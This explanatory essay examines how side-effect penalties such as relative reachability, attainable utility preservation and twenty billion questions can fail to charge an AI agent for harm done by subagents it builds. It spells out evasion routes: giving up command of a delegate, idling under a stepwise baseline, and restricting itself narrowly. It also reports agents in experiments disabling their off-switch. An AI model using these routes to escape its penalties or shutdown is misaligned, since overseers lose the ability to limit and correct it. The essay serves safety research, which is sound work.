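# How to count the actions of AI-built subagents against the AI that built them

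## What it means to charge a creator with its delegate's effects

An AI agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a task. Its designers can make it answer for harm in two ways. They can reduce its reward whenever it changes the world more than the task needs, or they can decide after harm has happened who caused it and who should bear the cost. Either way, the charge goes to whoever acted. But if the agent builds something else that does the harm, the builder may or may not be charged. Lawyers have dealt with a version of this problem for well over a century, because people set up companies to act for them. AI safety researchers came to it more recently, when they noticed that an agent could use a second agent to avoid a penalty.

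Agents that launch other agents are now ordinary commercial software. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, the AI model Claude can write a script that starts and coordinates other agents. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, a single run can use up to 1,000 agents, with no more than 16 at a time by default. Only the agents, not the script, read and write files and run commands. During a run, the user can only answer permission requests and stop the run or individual agents. An optional setting lets Claude decide when to use such a run for a task.

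### Creators, delegates and tools

A creator is an agent that builds, configures or launches something to act for it, and that thing is its delegate. A subagent is a delegate that chooses its own actions. A successor is a subagent that takes over the creator's task or replaces the creator. A tool is a delegate that makes no choices, such as a short script that deletes every file in one folder.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines good delegation more broadly, as a series of decisions about who does what that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. That is a sensible standard for a well-run system, but using it as a definition here would assume an answer to the disputed question of whether responsibility passes to the delegate, stays with the creator or rests on both. A creator in the plain sense may have transferred only the work.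 Tomašev and colleagues also worry about what happens when nobody settles who has authority, responsibility and accountability. If agent A hands a task to B, and B hands part of it to C, each may carry out its instructions without asking what they are for, and afterwards it is hard to find anyone to blame.

The line between a subagent and a tool is less firm than the definitions suggest. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong (2020) imagines a robot on a grid that assembles a second robot and sends it past a red button. We might judge the second robot's power by asking what would happen if it turned south and pressed the button. But it might be wired only to go straight ahead, or it might be a boulder that the first robot set rolling. The boulder can't turn because of its momentum, and the robot can't because of its program, but both limits come from the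 laws of physics. So a rule that charges creators differently for subagents and tools needs a test that nobody has, and it gives the creator a reason to build whichever kind it is charged less for. The term "delegate" covers both, so we can use it without sorting them first.

The creator's remaining power over its delegate matters more. Suppose the second robot would obey if the first shouted "go south". Then the first robot can have the button pressed in one turn without moving, and the second robot is in effect an extra limb. If the second robot ignores shouts, the first has lost that power, although it may have built the second to do exactly what it wanted. The creator can therefore have two kinds of control. Later control is the creator's power to change what the delegate does after launch. Design control is the creator's power, when building the delegate, to choose a version that would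 have acted differently. Someone who sets a boulder rolling has no later control over it but a good deal of design control, because they chose where to aim.

Both arrangements exist in Claude Code. Ordinarily, Claude decides turn by turn which subagents to start next. When it writes a script for a large run, the script controls what starts next and Claude receives only the final answer, so Claude influences the run mostly through what it wrote beforehand.

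### The storage server

In a hypothetical numerical example, an agent must empty a storage server and can build either of two cleaners to do the deleting.

| | Cleaner 1 | Cleaner 2 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Asks before deleting | Yes | No |
| Points the creator earns | 8 | 10 |
| Needed records lost | 0 | 40 |

The agent that built the two cleaners deletes nothing itself and gives no more orders after launch. Both cleaners count as subagents because each works through the files on its own. The penalty is 0.1 point for each needed record lost. Deletion suits the purpose because it is hard to undo. Tomašev and colleagues cite deleting a database as an example of an irreversible task, for which they want stricter limits on liability and authority than for drafting an email.

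The figures don't show whether the creator or its delegate bears the penalty. The points clearly go to the creator, and real systems work in much the same way. The Chinese company Moonshot AI sells a system in which one agent, the orchestrator, directs up to 300 sub-agents. According to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, the company trains only the orchestrator and leaves the sub-agents unchanged. The orchestrator's reward has three parts: the quality of the final result, how far the work really ran in parallel, and the share of sub-tasks completed. The orchestrator therefore earns credit for work that other agents did, but none of the three parts penalizes damage done along the way. If a designer added a penalty for damage but applied it only to the orchestrator's own actions, the orchestrator would have a reason to delegate the harmful part of the job.

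### Penalties before the act and responsibility after it

A side-effect penalty is an amount subtracted from an agent's reward for changing the world more than its task requires. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates the need for one with a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands on the quickest path, the robot will probably knock it over. Its designers could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they cannot list in advance everything else the robot might break, so the idea is to penalize changes to the environment in general. The penalty is calculated from predictions, before or during the action, and it succeeds if the agent chooses another path.

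A responsibility measure starts from harm that has already happened and assigns blame or cost for it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a householder who lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI comes to the house because the home network has been running through a defence contractor's access points. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the routing. Telling apart agents that copy and merge is a separate problem. Even with a perfect record of which agent did what, someone would still have to decide how much of the blame belongs to the householder, the assistant and the firms that made the agents.

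A rule that works well for assigning blame can work badly as a penalty. One example is the rule that a creator answers only for what it could still have stopped. This is appealing as a rule of blame because few people think it fair to blame someone for events they could no longer control. As a penalty it is dangerous, because an agent trained under it would learn that it is penalized less if it launches a delegate and cuts off contact than if it keeps the delegate under orders. Armstrong found the same trade-off in one of the penalties he examined, where the robot had to give up some control over the robot it built to avoid being penalized for having too much power.

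The opposite mismatch also occurs. Amodei and colleagues consider penalising influence itself, so that a cleaning robot would prefer not to carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it doesn't intend to use the water there. This is a reasonable penalty because it leaves a margin for mistakes, but as a measure of responsibility it would assign blame even when the electronics were undamaged.

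If several agents had a part in losing a record, a designer may charge each of them the full amount of the loss. This overcounting makes each agent more careful, but it also leaves some useful work undone. Compensation cannot be overcounted in this way, because the person who lost the record should recover its value only once, and the shares that the agents or their owners finally bear have to add up to the loss.

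The two calculations also use different information. When an agent calculates its own penalty, the result is only as accurate as its forecast. If it does not foresee the loss of 40 records, it will choose as though that loss carried no charge. Later investigators know the outcome. They can read the logs and ask what a careful builder would have checked, though they may also be tempted to treat whatever happened as foreseeable.

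The two tasks still overlap. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law should sanction AI agents directly, because a competent agent will refrain from harm if it expects a sanction that would set back its goal. If they are right, a responsibility rule announced in advance also works as a penalty, though a weaker one, since there is always a chance that nobody traces the harm. The rule must then be judged like any penalty, by what an agent would do if it knew the rule and wanted to minimize its sanction. The argument for direct sanctions requires an agent with lasting goals and something to lose. A cleaner that shuts down once the server is empty may have neither, which is a reason to charge its creator with its effects.

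### Terms for the calculations

Reward is the number that an agent tries to maximize, such as the points in the storage-server case. When rewards arrive over time, designers usually multiply each one by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, 10 points that arrive in three steps' time are worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 points today. On Armstrong's grid, discounting makes a robot's distance from a button that gives a reward a measure of its power. The further away the robot stands, the less the reward is worth to it, so a penalty on power can start to apply as the robot walks towards the button, before it has pressed anything.

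Charging an agent for changing the world requires a baseline, which is a state to measure the change from. The simplest baseline is the world as it was at the start, but Amodei and colleagues point out that the agent will then also resist changes from all other sources, including natural processes and the actions of other agents. A better baseline is the world as it would have become if the agent had acted passively, because this excludes changes that were coming anyway. Passivity is hard to define, though, since a robot that suddenly stops moving while carrying a heavy box may do more damage than one that carries on. Delegates make the baseline even harder to choose, because a delegate keeps working whether or not its creator does anything further.

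What would have happened otherwise is a causal question, and a structural causal model is a standard way to answer it. The model is a set of equations, one for each variable, that define how each variable depends on the others. A model of the robot and the vase might have two variables, the robot's route *R* and the state of the vase *V*. One equation sets *R* to the short route if the robot earns more by taking it. The other sets *V* to "broken" if *R* is the short route and "intact" if it is not.

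An intervention sets one variable by hand, discards that variable's equation and recalculates the rest. Setting *R* to the long route, which textbooks write as do(*R* = long), leaves the vase intact. Intervening differs from observing: anyone who finds the vase broken has reason to think the robot took the short route, but someone who breaks it with a hammer, do(*V* = broken), learns nothing about the route.

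In a causal model that includes a delegate, one can change what the creator builds (design control), the orders it sends after launch (later control), or only the delegate's action. The answer to how much the creator caused may depend on which of these is changed.

In law, a company is a person separate from its owners, and so, as Arbel and colleagues note, it can hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. If it cannot pay what it owes, its creditors ordinarily have no claim on the owners' other assets. If an owner sets up a company and it does harm, the owner may therefore lose only the money put into it. Courts make exceptions, which often depend on how far the owner controlled the company and what the owner used it for.

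The comparison with a creator and its delegate is close, but a company usually has some assets to pay with, and neither cleaner owns anything, so charging the delegate alone would amount to charging nobody. Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", a company that humans own and AI agents run, whose property a court could reach. Without something like this, a cleaner is like a shell company whose owner put no money in it.

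## Why side-effect penalties miss a subagent

Most side-effect penalties share one form, in which the agent receives its ordinary reward at each step minus a weight times a distance:

total reward = *r* − β × *d*(actual state, baseline state)

The reward *r* comes from the task. The distance *d* measures how far the actual state of the world is from the baseline, and the weight β sets how much that distance matters. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) explains the weight with two examples. In the first, a vase stands in the agent's path. Walking through it saves only a moment, so even a modest penalty makes the agent go around. In the second, the agent earns nothing unless it breaks eggs to make an omelette, and the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for the eggs. A ban on all irreversible acts would protect the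 vase, but it would also prevent the agent from making the omelette.

The formula has no term for who caused the distance. Whether it counts a subagent's effects depends on the designer's choice of *d* and baseline, and the usual choices miss some of those effects.

### Three measures of distance

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, penalises an agent for closing off options. The reachability *R*(*x*, *y*) of state *y* from state *x* is the discount factor raised to the number of steps the agent needs to get from *x* to *y* by the quickest route. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. The distance is the average loss of reachability:

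*d* = average over all states *s* of max(0, *R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(actual, *s*))

Because of the "max", a state that has become easier to reach adds nothing.

Suppose a robot can stand on the left or right of a room with two vases, each intact or broken, which makes eight possible states. With a discount factor of 1, each state is either reachable or not. While both vases are intact, the robot can reach all eight states, since it can still break either vase. With one vase broken it can reach only four, so it has lost four of the eight and the distance is 0.5. With both broken it can reach two, and the distance is 0.75. A cruder measure, which checks only whether the robot can return to the baseline, gives 1 in both cases, so once the robot has broken one vase, breaking the other adds no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues saw the same failure on a grid where the agent had to push a box out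 of its way. Under the crude measure, the agent pushed the box irreversibly into a corner. Under relative reachability, it took a slightly longer path and left the box movable.

However, the sensitivity fades fast, because each further vase adds half as much to the distance as the last. If the records on the storage server can be lost independently, the distance after 40 losses is less than 0.001 greater than after ten. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which would help a designer who knew which records people need.

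Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, have the designer pick a set of auxiliary goals, which need have nothing to do with the task. For each goal *i*, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect for that goal if, in state *s*, it took action *a* and from then on pursued the goal as well as possible. The penalty adds up the changes:

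penalty = sum over all goals of |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, do nothing)|

Turner and colleagues divide this by the sum of the "do nothing" values, so that the goals' units cancel, and multiply it by a weight. For example, an agent might be able to earn 4 and 6 points on two goals if it waited a step, and 5 and 3 points if it opened a door. The changes are 1 and 3, which add up to 4, and dividing by 10 gives 0.4. With their default weight of 0.67, the penalty for opening the door is about 0.27 points. Because of the vertical bars, the agent is penalized as much for becoming more able as for becoming less able.

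The argument is that arbitrary goals can protect things people care about because goals overlap. Wrecking a machine hinders every purpose that needs it, including purposes nobody thought to write down. Turner and colleagues tested this on small grids with randomly generated goals, and as few as five were enough to keep the agent from doing damage.

"Twenty billion questions" takes another route and leaves the agent's abilities out altogether. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose listing a vast number of unrelated facts about the world. Their examples are the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty compares how likely each combination of values *V* is if someone switches the AI on and if nobody ever does:

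penalty = largest value, over all combinations *V*, of |*P*(*V* given on) − *P*(*V* given off)|

For a single yes-or-no fact, the penalty is the difference the AI makes to its probability. If the Shanghai index has a 50% chance of closing higher with the AI off and a 52% chance with it on, the penalty is 0.02. The facts on the list, such as the one about Io, don't have to matter to anyone. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that an AI can't gain much power without disturbing something on a list this long and varied.

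Unlike the third measure, the first two depend on the best that one particular agent could do. Armstrong calls such penalties indexical. An indexical penalty can differ between two agents in the same room, because they stand in different places or have different powers.

Armstrong and Levinstein worried early on about an AI that modifies itself or makes copies. They were not fully reassured by the argument that an AI committed to low impact will ensure that its copies have low impact too. That argument works only if the copies' effects count toward the original's penalty, and with an indexical penalty they may not.

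### The robot beside the red button

Armstrong uses a grid example to show what goes wrong in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. The task reward comes when any robot steps on a blue button in the east. The penalty uses one auxiliary goal, worth one point the first time any robot steps on a red button. Nobody wants the red button pressed. It stands for a power the designers would rather the robot did not have.

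The value *V* of the auxiliary goal is how well the creator could do if it went straight to the red button. It equals the discount factor raised to the power of the number of moves between the creator and the button. The creator starts eight moves away, so with a discount factor of 0.9, *V* = 0.9⁸ = 0.43. The baseline is the world in which the creator never acts, where *V* stays at 0.43, and we assume for now that the penalty counts only increases in *V*. If the creator walks to the square next to the red button, *V* rises to 0.90 and the penalty is 0.47 times the weight the designer has chosen.

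Now suppose the creator has stayed at its starting point and a second robot, which it built, stands on that square. The second robot could press the red button in one move, but *V* measures what the creator could achieve, and the creator is still eight moves away. If the second robot takes no orders, *V* is still 0.43 and the penalty is zero. If it does take orders, the creator can act through it, so the penalty is the same as if the creator stood there itself.

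| Who stands next to the red button | *V* | Creator pays |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Nobody | 0.43 | 0 |
| The creator | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| A subagent that obeys the creator | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| A subagent that the creator cannot command | 0.43 | 0 |

The last two rows contain the central finding. The same robot is on the same square in both, and the only difference is whether the creator can still give it an order. *V* counts this later control in full but ignores the creator's control over the robot's design, because *V* is calculated from the present onward and the design has already been chosen. The creator can therefore lower its penalty by giving up the ability to command the robot.

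A creator can gain a lot by giving up control of its subagent. Two corridors lead to the blue button on Armstrong's grid. The short one takes nine moves and runs past the red button, while the winding one takes 28 and stays away from it. A point that arrives after nine moves is worth 0.39 at the start, and one that arrives after 28 is worth 0.05. If the penalty has a heavy weight, a creator working alone takes the winding corridor, but a subagent it doesn't control can take the short one without incurring the penalty. If assembling the subagent takes five turns, the point arrives after 14 and is worth 0.23, more than four times what the creator could get alone. Delegation remains the better option as long as assembly takes fewer than 19 turns.

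A one-way door in front of the blue button lets the creator take the winding route without a penalty, because it cannot get back to the red button once it has gone through. Without the door, the last stretch of the winding route is also within eight squares of the red button, so the creator is penalized whichever way it walks. It can then avoid the penalty only by sending a subagent.

Building the robot could in principle trigger the penalty before any of this happens. Armstrong argues that it need not, because building the robot doesn't have to change how quickly the creator itself could reach the red button.

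The penalty still counts some of the subagent's effects. If the red button is in the middle of the corridor, the subagent has to step on it. The creator could then score the auxiliary point by standing still and waiting, so *V* climbs towards 1 as the subagent approaches, and the creator is penalized by up to 0.57. This happens because *V* is the value of the creator's best option, and one of its options is to do nothing while the subagent acts, so *V* can never be lower than the value of what the subagent is actually going to bring about. The penalty therefore applies when the creator becomes able to press the button itself, but it applies to a subagent's behavior only when the subagent is actually going to press it. Armstrong describes this as attainable utility preservation turning into twenty billion questions.

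In an earlier version of the puzzle, the real danger was a power of teleportation, which a robot had the chance to acquire by getting close to the red button. The auxiliary goal discouraged the creator from acquiring this power, because teleportation would put it one step from the button wherever it stood. A subagent that never presses the button can acquire the power anyway. Twenty billion questions at least uses a list designed to catch any large expansion. Auxiliary goals chosen to measure one agent's abilities weren't designed for that, and may be a poor list of things for a subagent not to do.

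### What each baseline counts

The grid calculation used the full inaction baseline, in which the creator never does anything, and designers have had reasons to avoid that baseline. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, a vase travels along a conveyor belt towards a drop, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the agent is penalized at every step that the vase stays intact. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent lifted the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. When the baseline was the starting state instead, the agent interfered with other people's changes, as Amodei and colleagues had warned. In a conveyor-belt restaurant, it took a dish of sushi off the belt before a customer could eat it.

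The stepwise inaction baseline avoids both problems. At each step, it compares the actual state with the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at that step only. The agent is penalized once, when it lifts the vase, and afterwards has no penalty to remove by undoing the action. Turner and colleagues also wanted this baseline so that doing nothing would never be penalized.

That second property becomes a fault once the agent has built a subagent. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a companion post to his gridworld, Armstrong points out that the creator can stop acting after it launches its subagent. Its behavior then matches the baseline, so the two states being compared are identical and the distance between them is zero, whatever the subagent does. (If the environment has randomness in it, some noise remains.) This holds for any sensible distance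 measure, because the distance between a state and itself is zero. Even twenty billion questions fails here, although it doesn't depend on which agent did what.

In the storage server example, suppose that the second cleaner, which does not ask first, loses one needed record per step after launch while its creator sits idle. At every step, the stepwise comparison compares the actual server with what it would be if the creator had done nothing at that step. Since the creator did nothing, the two are identical and the penalty is zero. The creator keeps all 10 points and prefers this cleaner to the careful one, which earns 8. Full inaction instead uses a server that never had a cleaner as the baseline. If the designer applies the penalty once, at the end, forty lost records at 0.1 point each take away 4 points. That leaves the creator with 6, so it prefers the careful cleaner.

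A penalty that looks only one step ahead can fail even without subagents. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that people will switch off unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. With an auxiliary goal of staying on and a discount factor of 0.9, disabling the switch immediately is worth 10. Waiting one step is worth 9, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for disabling it immediately is the difference, which is only 1. The penalty would be 10 if the comparison were with a world in which the agent is switched off. Their simplest learning agent, which looked only one step ahead, disabled the switch.

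A rollout accounts for delayed effects. Before an action counts as harmless, the designer's model simulates the future twice, once after the action and once without it, with the agent idle both times, and compares the results. On the storage server, the simulation with the launch contains 40 deletions and the one without it contains none, so the creator is penalized at launch.

In a discussion under Armstrong's companion post, Victoria Krakovna, first author on the relative reachability paper, argued that there is little point in testing a stepwise baseline without rollouts on subagents, because it misses every delayed effect. With rollouts, she said, the creator escapes a penalty only for subagents that never achieve any auxiliary goal, and the designer can choose goals with that in mind. Armstrong replied that rollouts convert the stepwise baseline into a full inaction baseline that begins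 when the subagent does. The problem of the robot next to the red button then returns, because the robot never presses the button in the playthrough either. He added that a penalty for building a subagent deters the agent only if it exceeds the penalty for the alternatives. Any useful plan will incur some penalty, and the designer has to set the weight low enough for the agent to work at all.

The two positions are compatible. Rollouts catch what a subagent will do, if the forecast is good, but not what it could do. Krakovna also agreed that creators might gain from the conversion, using the example of a driver on a winding road who would crash by doing nothing. The stepwise baseline with rollouts compares each small turn of the wheel with that crash, so it heavily penalizes the driver at every bend. Full inaction carries no penalty for those turns. An agent in the driver's position could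 therefore greatly reduce its penalty by launching a subagent to change its baseline. Krakovna considered this a general fault in rollouts that someone would have to fix in any case.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) extends the comparison between an action and doing nothing at the same step from gridworlds to language models. It keeps the attainable-utility formula but replaces the auxiliary goals with overseers, which may be smaller models or any other source of scores. Each overseer scores each action the agent proposes and a cautious default action, and the penalty is the sum of the differences. The penalty's weight rises after a harmful outcome and falls after a safe one. On software tasks, weak overseers kept a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent close to the target rate of violations.

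An overseer that understands what a launch will lead to can score it accordingly, which a fixed set of goals can't do. But if the overseers let a bad launch through and the creator then picks the default action at each step, its penalty from then on is exactly zero, because the formula subtracts each score from itself. Raising the penalty's weight doesn't change this. The guarantee that Overman and Bayati prove requires that harm eventually stop once the agent is cautious enough. That condition fails if a delegate keeps deleting files while its creator waits.

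### Gaining power and losing it

When there is a subagent, a penalty on decreases in *V* works differently from the penalties on increases discussed so far. Armstrong moves the red button so that the creator starts 15 moves from it, with *V* = 0.9¹⁵ = 0.21, and lets the creator make its subagent mobile only by giving up its own legs. If the subagent takes no orders, the creator can no longer reach the button or have anyone reach it, so *V* falls to zero and the creator is penalized 0.21 at every step. Having the subagent press the button doesn't help for long, because the button works only once and *V* is zero afterwards. But if the subagent obeys, the creator keeps its power through it and incurs no penalty. A penalty on losing power therefore encourages the creator to keep control of the subagent, which is the opposite of what a penalty on gaining power does.

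The reason is a simple inequality. Whatever the creator can achieve by itself, creator and subagent can achieve together, so the value for the pair is at least as high as the value for the creator:

*V*(pair) ≥ *V*(creator)

If a penalty stops *V*(creator) from falling below the baseline, *V*(pair) can't fall below it either. But keeping *V*(creator) from rising doesn't limit how high *V*(pair) can go. On the first grid, the creator's value was 0.43, the same as the baseline, while the pair could have achieved 0.90 by working towards the red button together.

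Attainable utility preservation penalises both increases and decreases in attainable utility, so a creator has to avoid both at once. Armstrong thinks this is quite feasible. He compares it to keeping little cash in his pocket while carrying a bank card, which would let him get more whenever he liked.

Subagents can get round the penalty on gains in power, but that penalty is also what makes an agent accept being switched off. An agent that expects to be switched off has no power in its baseline, so escaping increases its power. Penalising only losses, as relative reachability does in its standard form, doesn't discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues found that, with a full-inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled the off-switch, whether the penalty measured reachability or attainable utility, while agents penalised for any change left it alone. Turner and colleagues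 found the same difference.

### Armstrong's results

Armstrong sums up his findings in two tables, one by type of penalty and one by name. Put together, they come to this:

| Penalty | Could the creator build a subagent? | Does the subagent neutralise the penalty under stepwise inaction? | Under full inaction? |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Twenty billion questions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No |
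| Attainable utility preservation | Probably | Yes | Mostly |

Every entry in the stepwise inaction column is "yes" because an idle creator is always at zero distance from its baseline. These entries assume that the comparison uses no rollouts, or that its rollouts simulate the creator doing something other than what it then does. If the rollouts simulate an idle creator and the creator does stay idle, the answers in the last column apply from the launch onwards.

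The twenty billion questions penalty lets the creator build a subagent, because a robot under construction in a workshop hardly changes the quantities on the list, such as the air pressure in Dhaka. Once the robot leaves the workshop and changes something on the list, the penalty applies just as if the creator had made the change, which is why the entry under full inaction is "no".

Relative reachability allows construction for a similar reason. Assembling a robot need not put any state out of reach, at least if the states don't record details of the creator and its machines. The "no" in its last column is less of an advantage than it seems, because the penalty covers only lost options, and a helper doesn't take options away. The penalty never limited how powerful the creator and subagent might become together, so a subagent has no such limit to undermine. The "no" also applies only when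 the penalty counts losses alone. Krakovna and colleagues also tested a version that penalises gains as well, which would be vulnerable to the same problem as attainable utility.

"Probably", in the bottom row, reflects that a new subagent usually makes its creator more capable, which a penalty on capability would penalize. Armstrong found ways to keep that penalty at zero in his examples and knew of no proof that it must be positive in general. "Mostly" means that the limit on losing power remains, but the limit on gaining power is gone, apart from a limit on what the subagent actually does with the auxiliary goals. He concludes that subagents undermine the intent of attainable utility preservation more than that of relative reachability, because attainable utility preservation was meant to keep an agent's power in check. It is still disputed how a designer might make the penalty count the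 subagent's power again, and whether the creator's motives make that unnecessary.

### An agent that ties its own hands

The fault can arise without a second robot. Armstrong traces it to the penalty's dependence on what the agent could do in future, which the agent can influence by restricting itself. If the creator on the first grid could fix its legs so that it couldn't turn while walking, it could go down the short corridor itself. It would pass beside the red button, unable to step onto it, and *V* would never rise above 0.43. (Under a penalty on any change, losing the red button altogether would incur a penalty of 0.43, so the restriction would have to be less drastic.) Building a subagent that takes no orders is a special case of this self-restriction, in which the creator gives up the option of commanding the subagent.

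This is strange behaviour for a reward maximiser. An agent with an ordinary reward has no motive to throw options away, because it can always decline to use them. Here, unused options reduce the agent's reward, so it will spend effort getting rid of them.

The auxiliary goals are there to detect power in general, not because they are worth protecting themselves. A robot that can't turn really can't press the red button, and people restrict themselves for good reasons too, but a restriction fitted closely to the auxiliary goals lowers the measured power and may leave everything else the agent can do untouched. A broad restriction would be a genuine safeguard, but it would probably also get in the way of the task, so the agent has good reason to prefer a narrow one.

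It is uncertain how far these results apply to real systems. Armstrong worked his cases out by hand, with one auxiliary goal and a creator that predicts its subagent perfectly. Turner and colleagues normally used 30 goals, and each one adds another value that the creator must keep near its baseline while it builds. Building also uses up materials, and a badly placed subagent can block its creator's path. Armstrong accepts that more goals mean more constraints, but he replies that a more capable agent also has more actions to choose from, and that the subagent may itself be clever enough to satisfy many constraints at once. He adds that the creator doesn't need a penalty of zero, only a lower one than its other plans would bring. His argument supports the existence of plans for building a subagent with a lower penalty, but it doesn't show that a trained agent would find one.

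The published experiments can't show whether side-effect penalties catch subagents, because none of the grids let the agent build anything. In Turner and colleagues' five environments, the agent could move in four directions or wait, and their full method passed all five. Krakovna and colleagues' grids held boxes, vases and sushi. The agent could do harm only through its own actions in these environments, so its good behaviour there is no evidence of how it would behave if it could delegate.

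## Ways to count a subagent's effects in the penalty

A penalty can miss a subagent's effects because it measures only what the creator could do, or because it compares the world with one in which the creator does nothing but the subagent keeps working. Designers have four main ways to close these gaps. They can penalize every change in the world, whoever makes it, add the subagent's power to the creator's, or treat the two as one agent. They can also leave the formula unchanged and require that people be able to stop whatever the creator builds.

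### Charging for every change

A penalty that uses the starting state as its baseline counts a subagent's effects in full, but it also counts the effects of other people's actions. This is why the agent in the conveyor-belt restaurant took the sushi.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, gave this fault an exact definition. Their agent earns a bonus, on top of its task reward, for remaining able to do other tasks afterwards. Each possible later task is to reach some state of the world. To see what the bonus encourages, take the task reward away. Let *W*(π) be the total discounted bonus that the agent collects by following policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions, and let π₀ be a default policy such as doing nothing. The bonus creates an interference incentive if

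*W*(π) > *W*(π₀) for at least one policy π.

In other words, an agent with no job to do would still gain by acting.

Their smallest example has two states, which we can read as "dish on the belt" and "dish eaten". By default the world passes from the first to the second and cannot return, but the agent has an action that keeps it in the first. With a discount factor of 0.9, two equally likely later tasks and a bonus weight of 1, the agent collects 0.95 in total if it keeps the dish on the belt and 0.545 if it lets the dish be eaten. The incentive to keep the dish on the belt disappears only if the task that needs the dish eaten is at least ten times as likely as the other.

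To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent with an imaginary one that has followed the default policy from the start. The real agent earns the bonus for a later task only to the extent that the imaginary one could have done it too. If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, saving it earns nothing. They prove that this removes interference incentives wherever the environment has no randomness. Their gridworld results, in incidents per episode, fit the proof:

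| Extra reward | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box stuck | Boxes stuck (two-box grid) |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For later tasks, no default policy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For later tasks, with default policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These figures come from calculating the bonus exactly. When a small neural network estimated the bonus instead, the agent took the sushi 0.05 times per episode with the default policy and 0.64 times without it. Even with the default policy, the agent still broke the vase in about one episode in eight.

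If the default policy is to do nothing, this is the full inaction baseline, which counts what a subagent does. Running the default world from the start makes a difference even compared with a stepwise baseline with rollouts. Krakovna and colleagues show this with an agent that must open a door to get to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline with rollouts penalises the agent when it opens the door, because the vase breaks in the simulation. After that, the default includes the broken vase, so closing the door would not reduce the penalty and the agent leaves it open. If the default world runs from the start, the vase in it is intact, so the agent reduces its penalty by closing the door.

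A launched subagent raises the same problem as the open door. Suppose the creator of the second cleaner can still stop it after ten of the 40 records are gone. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the creator has already been penalized for all 40, so saving the other 30 doesn't reduce its penalty. If the penalty covers changes of any kind, saving them may add to it. Under full inaction, each record saved reduces the penalty by 0.1 point. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, partly because it adds no penalty for doing nothing. This also means the creator can let the other 30 records be lost without further penalty.

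If the penalty is measured against full inaction, the difference between the actual world and the one without the agent grows the longer the agent works. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, warn that the agent then has a reason to undo old changes that other people have since planned around. They also note that protecting the agent's options does little to restrain a powerful agent, which can do great harm and still be able to reach most states afterwards. The bonus for later tasks shares this weakness, because without randomness it gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

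Penalising power regardless of the baseline gives the agent a reason to interfere with people again. A reader of *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* suggested penalising the level of the creator's attainable utility instead of its difference from what doing nothing would give, so an idle creator would no longer automatically get a penalty of zero. The reader saw that the agent would also want to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goals. In reply, Alex Turner, who had devised attainable utility preservation, described a lesser form of interference, in which the agent would stop people only from actually pursuing those goals.

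A designer can also measure harm to those affected without having to determine who acted. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that the future-task bonus and attainable utility preservation both protect the agent's own options, and instead prioritizes a limit on harm to the recipient of the agent's care. Such a limit could cover harm by a subagent as well as by its creator, as long as the creator's world model predicts that harm.

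### Adding the subagent's own power

On Armstrong's first grid, a subagent next to the red button could press it in one move, so its *V* is 0.90, while the creator's is still 0.43. Armstrong would like to add the subagent's *V* to the penalty, since the subagent could go south and the creator could have programmed it to do so.

This calculation needs a list of subagents and the set of policies each one might have followed, because *V* is the value of the best policy in that set. We can predict the path of Armstrong's boulder as it rolls past the button, but the boulder has no policies because it can't decide to go another way.

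Deciding what to hold fixed does not settle the matter. If a robot's program is fixed and drives it straight ahead, its *V* is zero and the penalty again fails to count it. If the program can vary but the body can't, the robot's *V* is 0.90, but so is the *V* of any programmable vehicle parked next to the button, no matter who left it there. The boulder has no program to vary. We could ask what would have happened if the creator had pushed it in another direction, but the answer would measure design control, not anything the boulder could do.

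Even when something is clearly a subagent, its baseline is undefined, because the world in which the creator did nothing contains no subagent whose *V* could be subtracted. Setting the missing *V* to zero gives a penalty of 0.90, and using the creator's own starting value gives 0.47.

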